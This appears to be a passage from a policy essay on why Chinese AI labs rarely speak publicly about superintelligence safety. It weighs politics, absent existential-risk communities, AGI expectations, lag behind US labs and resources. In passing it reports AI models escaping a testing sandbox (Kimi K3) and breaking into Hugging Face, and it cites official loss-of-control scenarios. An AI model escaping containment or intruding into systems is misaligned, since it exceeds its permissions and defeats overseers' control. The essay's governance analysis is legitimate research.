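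The July article makes it less likely that Qing's warning was a one-off. But in June, *Qiushi*'s website had also carried an article from another Party journal that took nearly the opposite view. Yang (2026), in *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, called the panic about machines replacing people a fog that could lead to strategic mistakes, and described AI as a tool of production without a mind of its own. A lab executive who read the site all year would have learned that the subject was open for discussion, but not what the Party wanted a company to say.

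### What worries the security minister

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026, during the argument over Amodei's proposal. Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen's greatest concern was that people would use deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" to damage social stability. Cyberattacks came second. Chen also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

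The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) presented Chen's essay as a warning about the Party's grip on power. Sacks likewise quotes Chen on the direct threat to China's political and ideological security. Chen describes hostile people using AI against the state, whereas Qing treats the AI itself as the problem.

For a Chinese company, the security minister's worries probably matter more than an article in a theory journal. Those worries also match the tests the company already has to pass, which are largely about what a chatbot says. A lab that wanted to show it took safety seriously would therefore have good reason to talk about rumours and hackers.

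The industry ministry's think tank, which runs many of the safety programmes for companies, published a 58-page report in November 2025 that prioritises AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to the summary in *AI Safety in China #24*, the report rates loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon. Leaks of data from chatbots rank higher. The report still recommends long-term preparation for loss of control.

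These statements don't amount to a taboo. Officials allow labs to discuss loss of control but don't require them to, and have given little sign of rewarding those that do. A lab therefore loses nothing by staying quiet, and it avoids the risk of saying the wrong thing.

### Did companies follow the signals?

If politics is the main cause of the silence, labs should have started to talk once officials did. The record is mixed.

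| Official signal | What companies did afterwards |
|---|---|
| September 2024: first framework with a loss-of-control scenario | December 2024: 17 companies sign safety commitments that leave out superintelligence |
| September 2025: second framework, with the principle of "preventing loss of control" | October 2025: Zhipu's chief executive signs the call for a ban |
| July 2026: Xi calls for AI to stay under human control | September and October 2026: Zhipu stages a release, ByteDance sets up a safety department, Moonshot limits cyberattacks with Kimi |
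| November 2026: *Qiushi* article on human survival | No similar company statement known by early December |

The December 2024 commitments followed official thinking closely in some ways. China Media Project found that ten of the 17 signers had contributed to the regulator's standards, which had been in preparation since February of that year. On this reading, the companies were joining a Party-led programme that puts political security first, and Western observers were wrong to see a consensus on catastrophic risk.

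But lack of permission can't be the whole explanation. Three months before the companies signed, the regulator's framework had described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. The companies could have borrowed that scenario but settled for a line about "uncontrollable elements". By December 2026, official language on loss of control had been available for 27 months, and none of the seven main labs was known to have used it in a framework of its own.

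One reply is that permission may not last. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe Chinese policymakers as cycling between control and growth, depending on how strong they think the country's technology and economy are. A lab that published a strict plan while officials were stressing safety might regret it once officials returned to stressing growth, so the sensible choice would be to wait for a binding rule.

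Zhipu's behaviour fits the political explanation least well. It made its Seoul promises in May 2024, four months before the first framework. The Chinese government's attendance at the British summit the previous November may have been enough of a signal, but every Chinese lab could see it and only Zhipu signed at Seoul.

The changes at companies in the autumn of 2026 came soon after Xi's speech, but also soon after the Hugging Face break-in and after Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox in August. The sandbox escape gave Moonshot reason to be careful even without the speech. Most of the changes were about misuse in any case.

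Scholars responded to Xi much more directly. On 11 August, 25 days after the speech, a Party journal in Jiangsu province published a set of essays that used the questions he had asked in Shanghai as headings. In *Answering the Questions of the Times on AI Development*, Tang (2026), a dean at Peking University, wrote that people obviously can't choose to be ruled by AI. Tang expected relations with AI to be dangerous until people treated one another more humanely. The labs seem to have produced nothing as quick or as close to Xi's wording.

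The recent growth of Chinese safety research doesn't predict company statements any better, since no company framework followed it. But most of that growth was at universities, and a community would need more time to get people into companies. The timing therefore counts against the idea that labs speak as soon as officials do. Except in Zhipu's case, it gives little support to the idea that labs say little because China lacks an existential-risk community.

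### If politics kept the communities small

Politics and the absence of existential-risk communities are harder to compare as explanations because politics is one cause of that absence. China's foreign NGO law makes it difficult to fund or recruit members, and effective altruists held back partly because they feared the censors. If labs are quiet because nobody inside them pushes for openness, and politics helped to keep such people out, both explanations are true. Giving politics 60% of the credit and the missing communities 40% would make little sense, since politics would have had part of its effect through the missing communities.

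Such percentages can be misleading. Suppose a lab speaks about superintelligence safety only if officials leave it enough room and some of its staff care enough to push for it, and suppose Chinese labs have neither. Loosening political limits or adding an existential-risk community would change nothing on its own, but doing both would get the labs talking. Someone who tested one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

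Comparing Chinese labs with each other helps separate the causes, because they all operate under the same national politics. Politics therefore can't easily explain why Zhipu's chief executive warns about superintelligence and DeepSeek's doesn't. Zhipu's contact with worried scientists is a better explanation, although DeepSeek reportedly faces special limits on talking to the media. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework also shows that the state tolerates such frameworks, at least from an institute it backs.

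Naver and G42 kept their Seoul promises without a local existential-risk community. Zhipu broke the same promise and faced no visible consequences at home. China has few independent groups that could impose any, largely because of politics.

Politics therefore explains the conditions all Chinese labs share: regulators who don't ask for a plan, few independent critics and few chances for a foreign movement to recruit. The missing communities could still explain why hardly any lab used the room that officials gave it after 2024. If so, labs with more worried staff should behave differently under the same rules, but only Zhipu offers much evidence that they do.

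The absence of existential-risk communities may also affect the politics. Zhang traces the earnestness of American talk about AI partly to effective altruism. People in the Bay Area find it easy to believe that Amodei means what he says, whereas analysts in Beijing, who rarely meet anyone like him, look for a commercial or strategic motive. If more of these analysts knew effective altruists, they might still reject Amodei's views on China but be slower to assume that the fear of AI was a trick.

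That familiarity would be harder to build now than in 2018. The AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism is the one Liu compared to Hitler, so a Chinese engineer who took an interest in the movement today might have to explain that interest to colleagues.

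## Do Chinese labs expect superintelligence, and do they see its safety as their job?

Most Chinese labs seem to expect AGI, usually in the modest sense of AI that can do people's jobs. Fewer seem to expect superintelligence, though Alibaba's chief executive calls it the ultimate goal. The labs mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, and they leave the hardest research to American labs that are a few months ahead. Chinese labs with this approach would have little to say about controlling superintelligence even if they faced no censorship.

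These attitudes explain part of the labs' silence, but the absence of existential-risk communities may help explain the attitudes. In the West, effective altruists and rationalists helped persuade people at the labs that superintelligence was coming and would be dangerous. Chinese labs may lack those beliefs because nobody close to them made that case.

### AI that can do human work

Jacques Thibodeau, who posts on LessWrong as jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take seriously the prospect of building AGI, but not artificial superintelligence (ASI). Thibodeau suspects this affects how they think about risk, and adds that such attitudes can change quickly.

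Alvin Wang Graylin came away with a similar picture after talking to people at the labs. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American non-profit, describes what he and his colleagues heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", with no suggestion of a conscious or godlike system, and see it as one long-term goal among several.

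This definition fits the dangers that Chinese lab staff mention. Chen Deli of DeepSeek worried about the end of human work, and Liu Shengyu worried about a few companies owning the best AI. Neither danger requires superintelligence, and loss of control doesn't either, at least in its milder forms. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't superintelligent, so a lab that expects only AGI still has some reason to plan for models that escape.

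The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, adds to the confusion because it can also mean general-purpose AI. According to a translator's note in Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese writers usually use it to mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human thinking. The term also has commercial appeal. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being all about bubbles.

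Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks the modest translation was safe in 2017 but no longer is. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Still, a Chinese lab that announces AGI as its goal may mean something much less ambitious than OpenAI does.

### A slower road, through robots

Many Chinese researchers also expect a different route to AGI. The main American labs are counting on recursive self-improvement in software, which could be very fast. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian traces the Chinese alternative through statements by founders and scientists there.

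Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes it as a loop. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. Before the machine acts, it uses a world model to predict how its surroundings will respond. The results of its action become a training signal, the model changes, and the loop starts again. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, makes the related argument that stored data contains only what people have already expressed, so an AI has to learn from the world to go beyond that.

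A robot can't pick up a million cups in an afternoon, so this loop is much slower than a software loop. Someone who expects AI to improve this way can also expect to notice and fix problems as they appear. On that view, a detailed plan for superintelligence would be premature.

Not everyone who holds this view is calm about AI, though. Andrew Yao considers robots crucial to AI's understanding of the physical world, yet he warns about extinction more strongly than any other eminent Chinese scientist. Not all the labs share the view, either. Qian sees no clear interest in robots at DeepSeek, and Zhipu still treats coding agents as central.

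Qian thinks the chip shortage is one reason the robot-based theory of AGI appeals. China's lack of computing power could decide the race if automated coding leads to AGI, whereas its factories would be an advantage if AGI depends on robots. In Wuhan, for instance, developers hope that data from every kind of human activity will help AGI emerge, according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes Chinese developers' different directions to constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. American labs have plenty of chips and a theory in which chips matter most, so each side may have come to favor the theory that suits its resources.

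Chinese labs' work can resemble that of American labs more than their public statements do. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It also fed records of its agents' work back into training. In February 2026, MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Neither lab described this as recursive self-improvement. Qian warns that Western analysts are looking for terms that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use.

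That warning could apply to safety as well, since Chinese labs may do relevant work without connecting it to superintelligence. But they publish few safety results of any kind, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain much of why they say little about superintelligence safety.

### Labs with bigger ambitions

Martin Chorzempa disagrees that Chinese labs care only about useful products. He told Thompson that he is "an outlier" in thinking Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. His evidence is that DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal, and that other labs talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash self-improvement. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human involvement.

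Alibaba is the clearest exception to Thibodeau's impression. In September 2025 Wu said that AGI was a certainty and that "the ultimate goal is ASI" (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). In June 2026 *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. In August Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* described leading companies around the world as turning from AGI towards superintelligence, though with many obstacles left.

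Together, these accounts give a rough picture of all seven main labs:

| Company | What its leaders say they want or expect | Route it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AGI | Mathematics and coding, language, and models that handle images as well as text |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence | Learning from the physical world |
| Zhipu | AGI through self-improvement | Coding agents, self-training, some physical AI |
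| Moonshot | AGI and global expansion | Coding agents |
| MiniMax | AGI that goes beyond text | Models for text, images and sound; coding agents |
| ByteDance | AGI | World models, among others |
| Tencent | Self-improvement as "a very plain idea" | World models |

Zhipu is the most interesting of the seven because its leaders connect the ambition with the danger. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, wrote to employees about a two-year "Touch High" plan for AGI research (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). Its four priorities are long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, full self-training and safety governance. The Chinese tech outlet Zimubang explained the safety priority by saying that people must limit AI's development as it surpasses human intelligence (*The Chinese Company Most Like Anthropic Wants to Move "Three Mountains"*, 2026). In November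 Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

Disbelief in superintelligence therefore can't be why Alibaba and Zhipu have published no safety plan. Alibaba's chief executive wants superintelligence but rarely mentions extreme risks. Zhipu's leaders do mention them and have made safety a company priority, but the company has no known public safety framework.

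### What the surveys can tell

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers at Chinese labs about superintelligence or extinction, so claims about their beliefs rest on interviews and speeches. The nearest substitutes are worldwide surveys and a poll of students.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, so only about one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate researchers' worry. The survey was also worldwide, so it doesn't show what engineers at Chinese labs think.

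AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, is more suggestive. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The survey is old, had only 352 respondents and grouped all of Asia together. But it makes it hard to argue that Chinese researchers have always been slower to believe in very capable AI.

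**Expecting superintelligence and fearing it are separate beliefs**, though Western discussions often treat them as one. In Corvino and Li's student survey, at most about a third of those who expected AI to become more intelligent than people also thought it could threaten the human race. The rest expected it without seeing that threat, much as Wu appears to.

### Letting the Americans go first

A lab that believes in the danger may still expect to rely on American safety work, as Chorzempa thinks Chinese labs do. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a method of training AI on people's preferences, which later labs could use without having to invent it. The leading lab is also likely to encounter a new danger first, so labs behind it can learn from its accidents.

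How well the strategy works depends on how far behind the follower is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, by finding the first day a public closed model had matched their scores. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days.

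Suppose an American lab builds a model with a dangerous new ability. It needs *d* days to find a way of controlling the model and *p* days to publish the method, and a Chinese lab then needs *a* days to apply it. If the Chinese lab is *L* days behind, it has the method in time only if

*d* + *p* + *a* ≤ *L*.

With *L* at 93, the American lab would have to solve the problem and share the solution in less than three months. That may be realistic for chatbots that give out dangerous recipes, but it looks very optimistic for superintelligence, since Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says his company doesn't yet have a plan. The American lab might also keep its best methods secret.

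The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, written after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private ones may be more reliable. Raschka points out that American labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

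All these estimates still give a follower only months to learn from the leaders, and they assume that the leaders keep advancing. If American labs paused for three months, as some of their staff would like, and Moonshot carried on, it could catch up with the public frontier and have no one ahead to learn from. Chinese labs can therefore rely less on following American labs as those labs become more cautious.

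Being a follower doesn't explain the silence by itself, either. Amazon's best open model was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet Amazon has had a frontier safety framework since February 2025. Naver and G42 weren't leaders when they published their frameworks. A follower has less to say about superintelligence than a leader, but it can still say which risks it tests for and when it would stop.

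The lag at release has shrunk from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This allows a rough test of whether trailing keeps labs quiet. If it does, Moonshot, the lab that has come closest, should be saying more, and to some extent it is. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes an unusually frank passage in Moonshot's launch announcement about how the company measured its model's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced that ability.

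Moonshot couldn't have left that job to Anthropic, because once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and Moonshot can't withdraw it. But the work is about misuse by people, so it shows only that a Chinese lab will accept responsibility for a danger it can see in its own product.

### Whose job is it?

Graylin's contacts described a narrower sense of responsibility. He found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of following the government's rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. Loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions are giving it more attention.

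Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed. He believed Chinese thinking on safety had changed a great deal in a year and that the country was building a network of bodies to test advanced models. But most of his examples came from outside the companies, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing. He found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory could legally demand access to a company's model before release.

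The two accounts are compatible. The companies can say that safety is the regulator's job, the regulator mostly checks content, and the institutes that study loss of control can't make the companies cooperate. As a result, nobody is clearly responsible for planning for superintelligence at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Chinese labs' attitude to safety may be changing. On 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

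### Chips, staff and money

Safety work also takes resources, and Chinese labs have fewer of them. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Labs therefore still train their best models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad, and adapting models to Chinese chips takes up engineers' time. Several people argued that American export controls make AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly.

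This argument is probably partly right, since testing a model thoroughly means running it many times. But the people making it want the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. The shortage also explains a lack of testing better than a lack of public statements. Executives can mention loss of control in an interview without using any chips, and writing a framework mostly takes a few people's time.

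Staff time is also scarce, since few people at each company seem to work on alignment, and lab employees such as Liu Shengyu feel they can't slow down. Graylin reports that the number of models has fallen dramatically since the previous year, when the Shanghai conference's exhibition featured more than 100. That decline may explain why they feel such pressure.

Chinese labs also earn little from AI services inside China, apart from video generation, and they increasingly depend on customers abroad. That dependence should in principle encourage them to talk about safety, as it did Naver, but many foreign customers may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and they can run it themselves.

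Lack of money can't fully explain why Chinese labs say little about superintelligence safety, because Zhipu has plenty. On 9 July 2026 it raised HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion) by selling new shares, and it planned to spend all of it by the end of 2027. Days later, Jiang (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* that the company was putting AGI ahead of quick profits. Zhipu therefore has enough money to write down what it would do if a self-training model went wrong.

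### Did the communities supply the belief?

Chinese labs may be quiet about superintelligence safety because few of them expect a dangerous superintelligence, rather than because China lacks existential-risk communities. But the two explanations may be connected, since some people at Western labs came to expect a dangerous superintelligence partly through the influence of others. Dario Amodei doubted the idea in 2011 and then spent ten years among people who argued about it.

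Matt Sheehan's comparison of the two countries suggests that those years of argument can lead people to interpret AI news in terms of AGI. In the United States, he told Thompson, AGI has "always been the anchor". Whenever an AI solves a famous mathematics problem or causes a safety incident, Americans ask whether AGI is close. China's leaders assess each event without presuming that it is. Their main policy, "AI+", is about adding AI to manufacturing, science and other industries. Sheehan says safety advocates have long been drawn to the conclusion that AGI is close, but he doesn't say the Americans are wrong.

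A lab without that anchor could see an agent's escape from a sandbox as a security bug to fix, while a lab with it would see an early version of the problem it most fears and have a reason to say so. But Sheehan was describing political leaders, who read far less about AI than lab staff do. The American interpretation is also widely available in China.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. This could be because communities spread the belief by teaching the ideas, or because worried people read more about what worries them. The evidence from the Chinese students can't show which explanation is right, because nobody tested how well they knew the arguments.

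If the communities do produce belief, treating belief as a separate cause would understate how much the communities explain, because belief would already reflect their influence. The middle version of the missing-community explanation would then have more support than the evidence on belief first suggests.

The evidence only partly supports this explanation, because Chinese beliefs have other sources. Robots are appealing partly because of the chip shortage, which a larger effective altruism community in Beijing wouldn't have ended. Wu came to want superintelligence without any known help from either movement. The absence of these communities better explains why ambitious Chinese executives aren't more afraid than why other executives lack that ambition.

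People who move between American and Chinese AI circles may eventually show how much an existential-risk community matters. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent and spoke at a summit on AGI in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). *Topology of "China AI"* interviews an engineer, known only as H, who studied in California, leads an open-source project at one of China's largest tech companies and debates on LessWrong. According to the missing-community explanation, Chinese labs lack employees like H. One such engineer is unlikely to change what a huge company says, but a few dozen in senior jobs might.
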